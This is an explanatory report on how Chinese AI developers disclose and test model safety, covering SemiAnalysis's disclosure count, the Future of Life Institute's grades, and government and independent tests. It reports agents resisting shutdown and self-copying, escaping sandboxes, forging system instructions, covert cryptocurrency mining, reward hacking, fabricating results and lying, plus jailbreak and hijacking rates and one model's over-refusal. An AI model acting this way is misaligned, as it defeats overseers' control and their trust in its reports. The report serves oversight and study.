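Z.ai and MiniMax have the weakest excuse for not publishing a framework, since both promised one in the Seoul commitments. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model in the summer of 2026, has made no such pledge and has no known policy, so outsiders cannot look up what it would consider too dangerous to publish.

A company without a published policy may still act on severe risks. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, so both evidently have some way of deciding that an ability is too dangerous to release. But neither has published the level of risk that prompted this, and outsiders can't tell whether the same standard will apply to the next model.

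## Safety test results the companies publish

Chinese frontier developers publish safety test results for only a small share of their models. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported finding such results for 31, or 3.6 per cent, of the 857 releases it could identify from China's nine leading developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

The researchers collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, according to Arab48. They recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether people could download its weights. They then searched each model's card, launch notes and technical report for safety results.

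A release counted only if these documents gave a number or a substantive conclusion about that model. The result could concern harmful or toxic output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. General claims, like those in DeepSeek's public description of its training, did not count.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
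|---|---|---|
| Model-specific result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Model-specific result available only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no qualifying result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis reported the 9, the 813 and the total of 31 results. The 22 and the 13 come from subtraction. Press accounts don't describe the 13 releases, but they are probably models whose documents mention safety training or testing in general terms, since SemiAnalysis excluded such statements from its results.

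More than two-thirds of the results came after launch, too late to change any open weights that people had already downloaded.

### How much the 3.6 per cent proves

Baptista points out in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the figure measures public disclosure, not whether the companies tested their models internally. SemiAnalysis also limits its finding to the documents it examined, so it may have missed results that a company published elsewhere.

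The percentage also looks worse because SemiAnalysis counted every size and version of a model as a separate release. The table shows how much this could change the percentage if the average model family contained five or ten releases. These family sizes are invented, and the assumption that all 31 results belong to different families favours the companies.

| Average releases per family | Number of families | Families with any result | Families with a result at launch |
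|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no grouping) | 857 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 171 | 18% | 5% |
| 10 | 86 | 36% | 10% |

The share with any result changes greatly, so the 3.6 per cent does not show that Chinese developers ignore safety for 96 per cent of their important models. But even with ten releases per family, about nine families in ten would have launched without a published result.

Including research models affects the share less. If SemiAnalysis had excluded all 116, the share would have risen only to 4.2 per cent, even if all 31 results were for product models.

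The count also covers more than five years of releases and gives a model from 2021 the same weight as one from 2026, although the Seoul commitments, the first pledge that any of the nine companies is known to have broken, date only from May 2024. Press accounts of the study don't break the count down by year, which would show whether companies have recently begun to publish more. They also don't give a separate figure for flagship models, which would be the most useful number for judging frontier risk.

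A release counts whether its published result is a score for toxic language or a test of whether the model can help make a pathogen. At most 31 releases therefore have published dangerous-capability results, and the true number is probably lower.

SemiAnalysis warned against treating the companies' individual shares as a safety ranking. The number of results is also small, at 31 among nine companies, or three to four each on average, so a single technical report covering several models could move a company well up the list.

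This study also cannot show how far Chinese companies are behind American ones. The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers, among which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. A fair comparison would apply the same rules to all of both countries' models, including the small and specialised ones that attract little attention.

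### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

DeepSeek published one of the most detailed safety evaluations from a Chinese developer for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before it answers. The evaluation is in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek had released the model's weights in January, so people could use and modify the model for about eight months without these results.

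The evaluation has four parts:

- **Public benchmarks.** DeepSeek used six: SimpleSafetyTests, BBQ, Anthropic's red-team questions, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench. Most of them test how a model responds to harmful requests. BBQ looks for social bias, and XSTest also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions.
- **An internal benchmark.** DeepSeek wrote its own questions and sorted them by type of risk.
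- **Tests in many languages.** These check whether safety training still works when the user doesn't write in English or Chinese.
- **Jailbreak tests.** DeepSeek put harmful questions to the model in a form meant to get around its refusals.

DeepSeek compared R1 with models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also tested R1 alone and with the risk-control system it uses on its own service. This system checks a conversation against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether to withdraw the answer.

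DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, roughly on par with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and that adding the risk-control system raised its safety to a superior level. But Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that R1's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models.

DeepSeek was right to publish both sets of results, because they apply to different users. The better results are for R1 on DeepSeek's website, which includes a risk-control system, and the worse ones are for the downloadable weights, which come without it. If DeepSeek had published only the results with the risk-control system, a business that installed R1 on its own computers could have thought the model was much safer than it was.

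The better results are also in some doubt. Researchers at the China Media Project wrote that a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's website took them about five minutes and produced instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax. They presumed that the risk-control system was active. Their account is informal and gives no success rate, so it can't disprove DeepSeek's scores, but it suggests that the system missed at least one well-known technique.

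Even if R1 and GPT-4o give harmful answers equally often, R1 could be more dangerous because its greater scientific ability may make those answers better. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 71.5 per cent for R1 and 49.9 per cent for the same version of GPT-4o. Measuring the difference in danger would have required a dangerous-capability evaluation, but DeepSeek mainly tested whether R1 would respond unsafely.

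DeepSeek doesn't appear to have made such evaluations routine. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, states that the company documented no safety testing before it published the weights of V3.2, a later model. The post argues for making safety policies compulsory in China, so it is not a neutral source, but a test documented before the weights were published would disprove its claim.

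### What the companies disclose about their agents

By 2026, the most revealing safety information was often in the sections of technical papers on how companies trained their agents. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, surveyed that year's papers to find out what Chinese developers admit about agents that misbehave.

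The common problem in these papers is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. It can be fairly harmless. DeepSeek trained R1 using a second model that scored how helpful its answers were. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the scores rose while R1's performance on programming problems fell, because R1 had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

An agent with access to a computer has more ways to cheat. If its task is to repair a program, for example, it can search the internet for someone else's solution. Developers try to prevent this by running agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer and from most or all of the internet. Reward hacking was a main cause of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026.

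| Developer | What it disclosed in 2026 | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems | No major omission noted by Colville |
| Z.ai | Agents used network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside | No major omission noted by Colville |
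| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 and competing models tried to leave a sandbox to obtain answers | Whether the attempts succeeded |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing | Whether its agents looked for answers outside the sandbox |
| MiniMax | Its models gamed their rewards in mathematical proofs and in training for realistic chatbots | Whether its agents tried to leave a sandbox |

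Colville found DeepSeek the most forthcoming of these companies and MiniMax the most opaque. He cites no comparable disclosures from ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu or StepFun.

DeepSeek's account is valuable because it describes behaviour that a company might prefer to hide. An agent may break a rule unintentionally when it uses an open network connection. Finding another route after being refused access is harder to excuse, and forging system instructions is more worrying still, because developers rely on those instructions to control a model. For people worried about loss of control, this account is more useful than another refusal score, but Colville doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or what DeepSeek changed in response, which they would also need to know.

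Alibaba came closer to a proper test. In a paper from late September, after SemiAnalysis's count ended, the company's AI division compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox. Alibaba had an obvious interest in a competitor's model looking worse than its own, although it admitted that Qwen3.8 had also tried to leave. The researchers didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the test doesn't show how good the models were at escaping.

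Moonshot said Kimi K3 caused crashes because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". An outside test suggests that this exploration may go further than the company has described. In August the American start-up Frontier Security ran K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that allowed access to certain websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. The sandbox permitted the visit, so it was not an escape. Moonshot probably saw similar behaviour during training, but its technical papers do not mention it.

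None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or attacked another organisation's systems, and outside evaluators have found no evidence of this either. This offers little reassurance, because the companies decide what goes into their papers. The behaviour that Chinese companies have disclosed could also be an early stage of the same problem, since OpenAI's agents began with a route that their sandbox allowed, an internal software installation tool with internet access.

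The government can also affect what a company publishes. Colville reports that Z.ai posted a list of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3 on its website. Z.ai said all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and now says on its website that future findings will appear through state databases. China's strict rules on disclosing vulnerabilities are a plausible legal reason for the change, though Colville cites no order from a regulator. Outsiders have lost a convenient source of evidence about the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

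### Tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together

The Indian Express reported a SemiAnalysis finding that, as of 15 September 2026, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more important than the 3.6 per cent because it concerns the most capable models and doesn't depend on how many small versions a company publishes.

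Running all three kinds of test on the same model matters because results from different models are hard to combine. If a company tests one model for cyber risk and its successor only for biological risk, nobody knows whether the successor poses a greater cyber risk.

The disclosures above cover only part of what is needed. The papers on agents contain evidence about loss of control, but most of it came up during training rather than in tests designed to look for it. Neither those papers nor DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 shows how much a model would help someone develop a biological weapon.

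Developers may have done more testing in private. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 covers all three risks and requires an assessment before each release, and the company had probably tried such tests before writing it. But its published results don't show that it tested for frontier risks before 2026, and its earlier public statements give no sign of such tests. Its general document on training lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as risks of misuse, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

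Concordia AI designed and ran the tests in the assessment of DeepSeek V4-Pro published in November 2026, so the results are not DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek has now promised to publish model cards with every general-purpose model, and these would contain its own test results.

### Why companies publish so little

Several people in the Chinese AI industry who spoke to Asia Society at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference argued that American chip restrictions can undermine safety because they leave companies with less computing power for testing.

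A lack of chips is a reasonable explanation for some missing tests, since a cyber evaluation in which an agent works for many hours, over hundreds of attempts, can be expensive. But the simpler tests that SemiAnalysis also accepted are cheap. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of turning an existing base model into R1, including an experimental predecessor, at 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $294,000. Asking the finished model a few thousand questions would cost a tiny fraction of that. A lack of chips also can't explain why a company would withhold results it already has.

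Publishing safety results can hurt a company's reputation. DeepSeek voluntarily disclosed R1's poor jailbreak results, and Lingua Sinica then used them to argue that China was behind on a basic safety problem. Critics had no such figures to quote from companies that hadn't published jailbreak results.

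## Outside ratings of company practice

The Future of Life Institute uses scattered evidence about safety work to give AI companies grades that are meant to be comparable. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F. The Index does not grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun, so it covers only a third of China's leading developers.

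### How the Index works

The institute chose companies mainly by their models' performance on the Arena leaderboard of 11 April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia were each represented. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept the company for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research.

Staff then gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including model cards, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters that rarely become public, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

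Seven specialists in AI safety and governance reviewed the evidence, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their own expertise from A to F, using fixed descriptions of good and bad practice, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each of the six domains, and then averaged the six results. Each domain therefore counts equally, although one has ten indicators and others have four.

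The published letter grades appear to be rounded down. A D- is worth 0.7 and a D is worth 1.0, so Z.ai's score of 0.88 counts as a D-. An F can mean any score from zero to just under 0.7.

### The grades

| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
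| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated |

The three Chinese companies are all in the lower half, but so are an American company and a European one, and no company scored above a C+. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

Z.ai's and DeepSeek's ratings have both dropped since the winter. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel, so the lower ratings don't necessarily mean that the companies became less careful.

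The domain grades are more informative. The table includes Anthropic, Meta and Mistral to show the top, middle and bottom of the rest of the field.

| Domain and number of indicators | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6): dangerous-capability tests and outside checks | F | F | F | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current Harms (9): benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C- | C- | D- | B- | D- | F |
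| Safety Frameworks (4): published risk policies | D- | D- | F | B- | C- | F |
| Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | F | F | F | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability (4): company structure and whistleblowing | F | D- | F | B | D+ | F |
| Information Sharing (10): transparency, voluntary commitments, policy positions | D | D | D- | B+ | D+ | D- |

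Z.ai and Alibaba did best in Current Harms, where outsiders can test the models themselves. They did much worse in Risk Assessment, where most of the evidence has to come from the developer, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy.

### Evidence on testing

For Risk Assessment, the institute found no published details of dangerous-capability evaluations for Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or DeepSeek V4. According to the grading sheets, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety tests, but outsiders don't know what those tests were.

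Z.ai published one relevant number, GLM-5's score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute judged the score unrelated to risk assessment. The same score can be used to advertise a model's skill or to warn of a danger, and Z.ai has not published a threshold for how much skill would be too much.

Z.ai said in the survey that it had commissioned no external safety testing before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing at Alibaba or DeepSeek. None of the three has a public programme that pays outsiders for finding safety flaws in its models.

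All nine companies share some of these gaps. None had an independent review of its safety evaluations, and none reported a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, although Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier one.

### Evidence from the models themselves

The Current Harms grades draw on four sets of public benchmarks, which tested slightly newer models from Z.ai and Alibaba. Some of the results are surprisingly good.

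| Test | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.6 Max | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety: common harms such as violence and fraud (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench: requests that break regulations or company policies (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MASK: lying under pressure (lower is better) | 15.8 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 17.1 | 9.9 |
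| Agent Red Teaming: attacks on AI agents (lower is better) | 75.8 | No result | 90.9 | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| Hazardous virology questions (lower is better) | 98.4 | 99.5 | 100 | 42.3 | 84.0 |

Among the models with results, Alibaba's had the highest HELM Safety score and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score. GLM-5.1 may have scored so high partly because it refuses too much. It scored 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that includes harmless questions, while every other model scored at least 0.75.

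The virology test matters more for frontier risk because it uses expert-level questions that specialists think a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, so they apparently measure how often a model failed to refuse. If so, the three Chinese models refused almost none of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better, at 99.5, but Google can filter requests to its hosted service. Z.ai and DeepSeek cannot do this when people run their models from downloaded weights.

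The reviewers also considered past incidents. During a training run, an Alibaba agent called ROME began probing internal networks without being instructed to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this activity before the research team did. The researchers described the episode in a paper, and the reviewers credited Alibaba with handling it properly.

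DeepSeek's main incident was an ordinary security failure, a database left open to anyone on the internet, which the security company Wiz found in 2025. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek closed the database within about half an hour of Wiz's first attempts to make contact, but never replied to Wiz.

### Evidence on organisation and openness

Z.ai and Alibaba had no safety framework, and both received a D- for Safety Frameworks. The reviewers raised their grades slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. At Alibaba, the team that builds the Qwen models and the company's security team both work on safety. This shows that people at Alibaba are responsible for safety, but not whether either team can stop a release. Signing the Chinese safety commitments also helped a little, although one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a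 reference".

None of the three companies has published a whistleblowing policy, which would tell employees how to report a danger and protect them from punishment. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. Such a policy is especially valuable at a company that publishes little, because an employee may be the only person able to warn outsiders.

The reviewers disagreed about what to conclude from the lack of evidence. Some found little to evaluate at Z.ai and DeepSeek, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation at either company. Alibaba received a higher governance grade than both, although reviewers cited its retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

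All three companies keep their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) private, and none publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave. The reviewers still found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful incident-response infrastructure. The grading sheets list incident-response measures under Alibaba's name but cite the company survey, which Alibaba didn't answer, so the measures may belong to Z.ai.

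### The objection to a "Western lens"

Industry insiders argued in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, published shortly before the Lunar New Year of 2026, that Chinese companies reduce AI risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them from a Western perspective. Their objection also applies to the summer Index, which came out months later.

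The objection is partly right. The Information Sharing domain has separate indicators for reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, signing the EU's Code of Practice and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. China isn't a member of the G7, and the domain has no indicator for the Chinese industry's own commitments. The call to prohibit superintelligence is also a policy position that a careful company could reasonably reject.

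The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that a fair comparison is difficult. It suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things. To reduce the bias, it gave the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. Chinese law helped the companies on one indicator. The institute credited all three with watermarking AI-generated text because China's labelling rules require it, but found no text watermarks in use at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

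Information Sharing is one of the Chinese companies' better domains, so leaving it out would slightly lower all three companies' averages. Its Western elements therefore can't explain the low overall grades either.

The objection is weakest on Risk Assessment, because Chinese documents describe many of the same dangers. A draft Shanghai standard for testing large models lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among high-risk capabilities, although its detailed requirements cover only cyberattacks. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework recommends regular tests for loss of control. Someone who judged DeepSeek only by these documents would still want to see its test results.

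### Are Chinese models capable enough to need such measures?

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, according to a Reuters report cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Korea Times column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg. He said Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

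The idea behind this is sensible, since a model that can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need expensive safeguards against that use. The capability thresholds in Western safety frameworks follow the same principle.

But a developer has to test its model to know that the model is below a threshold. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 fell short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement after measuring how well the model handled research and engineering tasks. If Z.ai or Alibaba believes its models are too weak to be dangerous, publishing test results would be the natural way to show it.

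The argument also won't hold for long. By June 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as "High" for both biological and cyber risks. Chinese models are about half a year behind, so some could reach a similar level around the end of 2026. Developers that wait until the risks feel real will have little time to build safeguards.

Thorbecke argues in the Korea Times column that the problems have already begun. Thorbecke points out that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Thorbecke also cites Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3, which is weak evidence of a dangerous ability because the sandbox allowed the connection. The test is better evidence that an agent doesn't have to be the world's most capable model to do something its operators didn't intend.

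### Deference to regulators

The reviewers criticized the Chinese companies most harshly over their plans for controlling much more advanced AI. They called leaving this entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

Waiting for government instructions makes more sense in China than it would in the United States, so a company that waits isn't necessarily indifferent to safety. The law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and companies often follow even draft rules, partly to keep the regulators' goodwill.

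There are no binding instructions on frontier risk yet, as the Future of Life Institute also found. A company that took the non-binding guidance seriously would already be running some of these tests, and publishing them would be a good answer to the criticism that it is passive.

The Western companies Meta, xAI and Mistral also received an F for Existential Safety, and the reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit safety strategy. The leaders scored higher mainly because they do more relevant research and support outside researchers.

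### Grades that later events could change

The Index is already out of date in several respects. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July, and its later briefs cover developments that came too late for the institute's reviewers. ByteDance has set up a new safety department, and Moonshot has restricted Kimi's offensive cyber abilities. The Index has not graded either company, but both would have more safety measures to show if the institute included them in a future edition.

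Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 could count in its favour under Safety Frameworks, where one indicator covers measures to reduce risk. Alibaba's late September comparison of agents that tried to leave a sandbox could help the company under Risk Assessment because it tested for a specific kind of dangerous behaviour. Both companies would still lack published frameworks, which the reviewers most wanted to see.

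The Western companies' grades could change too. The institute stopped collecting evidence more than a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the incident did not affect OpenAI's C grade.

DeepSeek has the most to gain, because it published its risk policy six months after the cut-off. Its overall score is 0.23 points below a D-. Each domain is a sixth of the total, so for the policy alone to lift DeepSeek out of the F range, it would have to raise the company's Safety Frameworks score by about 1.4 points. That would require a grade between D+ and C in the domain, depending on how low DeepSeek's F was. xAI received a D for its framework and Meta a C-, so a higher overall grade is possible but far from certain.

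Test results in DeepSeek's promised model cards could raise its Risk Assessment grade too. Concordia AI's assessment of V4-Pro may help less, because the relevant indicator covers outside testing before release, and the assessment appeared in November, at least six months after V4-Pro became available. DeepSeek will also benefit only if it is still in the Index. The institute kept it for only one extra edition, so its place in the next one may depend on how its newer models rank.

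## Independent tests of the models

Outside researchers can test any public model without asking its developer, so their results don't depend on what the company chooses to disclose. They can find out how well a model resists misuse and how it behaves as an agent. These tests also show whether the developer's safety work had an effect, but not what that work was or whether the company monitors for misuse after release.

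### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses hidden or misleading instructions to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

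Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better nine months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes five tests of its safeguards and security:

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them in both cases |
| Writing exploits as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
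| Sensitive biological questions | Questions with and without public jailbreaks | Answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones |
| Hijacking with known attacks | The most effective of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for attacks that work on this model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than closed American ones |

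The first two results suggest that GLM-5.2 is much better at recognising openly criminal requests than dangerous work. Dangerous work is hard to tell apart from legitimate work, because security researchers also write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) to prove that a flaw is real. The biology result is more worrying, since American developers have shown that a model can refuse far more of these questions.

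CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters switched on. It downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them without added filters. The results fairly compare what an attacker can get from each model, but not how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own API might have given different results.

A test of DeepSeek's hosted service suggests that its API adds little protection. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but its safeguards failed in 98 to 100 per cent of cases under three kinds of attack that needed little skill.

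One of those attacks had already circulated on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. This is better evidence about DeepSeek's safety work than the failure rates are, because the company could have found the weakness by trying a publicly known attack on its new model. Either it didn't try, or it tried and released the model anyway. But Struppek and colleagues give no results for Western models under the same attacks, so their test doesn't show how unusual DeepSeek was.

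In July 2026, UK AISI similarly found that V4-Pro's refusals of cyber tasks took very little effort to overcome, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it also makes the model less useful. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming when jailbroken.

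All these tests understate the danger of open weights, because the testers relied on prompts and attacks through the ordinary interface. None of them retrained the models to remove their refusals, which an attacker with the weights could do.

### Kimi K3's cyber abilities

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service. They first asked it to write exploits for 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

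The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

K3's single success matters more than its average because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate reliably. The true rate could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one complete attack.

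Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path that its designers had deliberately left open. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. The institutes tested the American models with their filters off to measure their full abilities, so the test doesn't show whose safeguards are better. The assessment was also preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

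Chinese officials seem to have judged K3's general level similarly. A foreign diplomat told Reuters that the Cyberspace Administration of China had said in July that K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models.

### What Kimi K3 did in the sandbox

In August, the start-up Frontier Security was testing K3's defensive cybersecurity skills when the model reached GitHub from a misconfigured sandbox. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that K3 found the gap while inspecting its surroundings, then used the benchmark's reference solutions on GitHub to answer the test.

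Frontier Security had built its sandbox with Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and the two organisations disagreed about who was responsible for the gap in the sandbox. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that UK AISI rejected the start-up's account as inaccurate and irresponsible, saying that users have to configure Inspect for their own needs and can follow published guidance. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

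This dispute is about the quality of the test environment. Either way, K3 looked up answers it was supposed to work out. Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, said this showed that K3 lacked safeguards that other advanced models usually have.

The evidence for that comparison is weak. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, and some broke into real systems. According to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models or models whose safeguards the testers had deliberately lowered. K3's case is more serious because anyone could already use the version that Frontier Security tested.

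K3 didn't attack anyone, but the answers were available on a public website. The test therefore can't show what K3 would have done if it had needed to break into another system to find them.

### Deception and self-copying

In late September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents on agents that use Chinese models. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described deception, self-copying or attempts to get around limits.

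Researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had AI agents bid against each other for simulated contracts. Each agent had information on what its product could do and what the customer wanted. The share of sessions in which agents made at least one false claim was 88 per cent for both Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and 84 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, the researchers' measure of deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

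**Hidden failures.** Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested 11 agents on tasks with broken tools and missing files. Agents guessed answers, swapped in other sources, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting that they couldn't do the task. The researchers told Reuters that this differed from ordinary AI errors because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

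**Self-copying.** At Fudan University in Shanghai, an agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found information that its operators were going to replace it. It then copied itself to another computing environment without being told to.

American models behaved similarly in the tender experiment, and agents using American models also hid failures in the second study. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, told Reuters that these were the warning signs American laboratories were seeing, but in less capable systems. He didn't think they were particularly dangerous yet.

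Most of the cases come from experiments that researchers designed to bring out bad behaviour. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in normal use. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the open internet or evaded a real shutdown.

### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek V4.1

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. This is one of the most detailed Chinese assessments of a named model. etnet's *機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong financial news service, says that Fangcun wrote five of the evaluations itself and included three earlier versions for comparison (V4 Flash, V4 Pro and the September V4.1 Flash).

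The new version did better than the V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Its remaining problems appeared mainly when it was trying to finish a job. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests in which it was warned of an imminent shutdown. This fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

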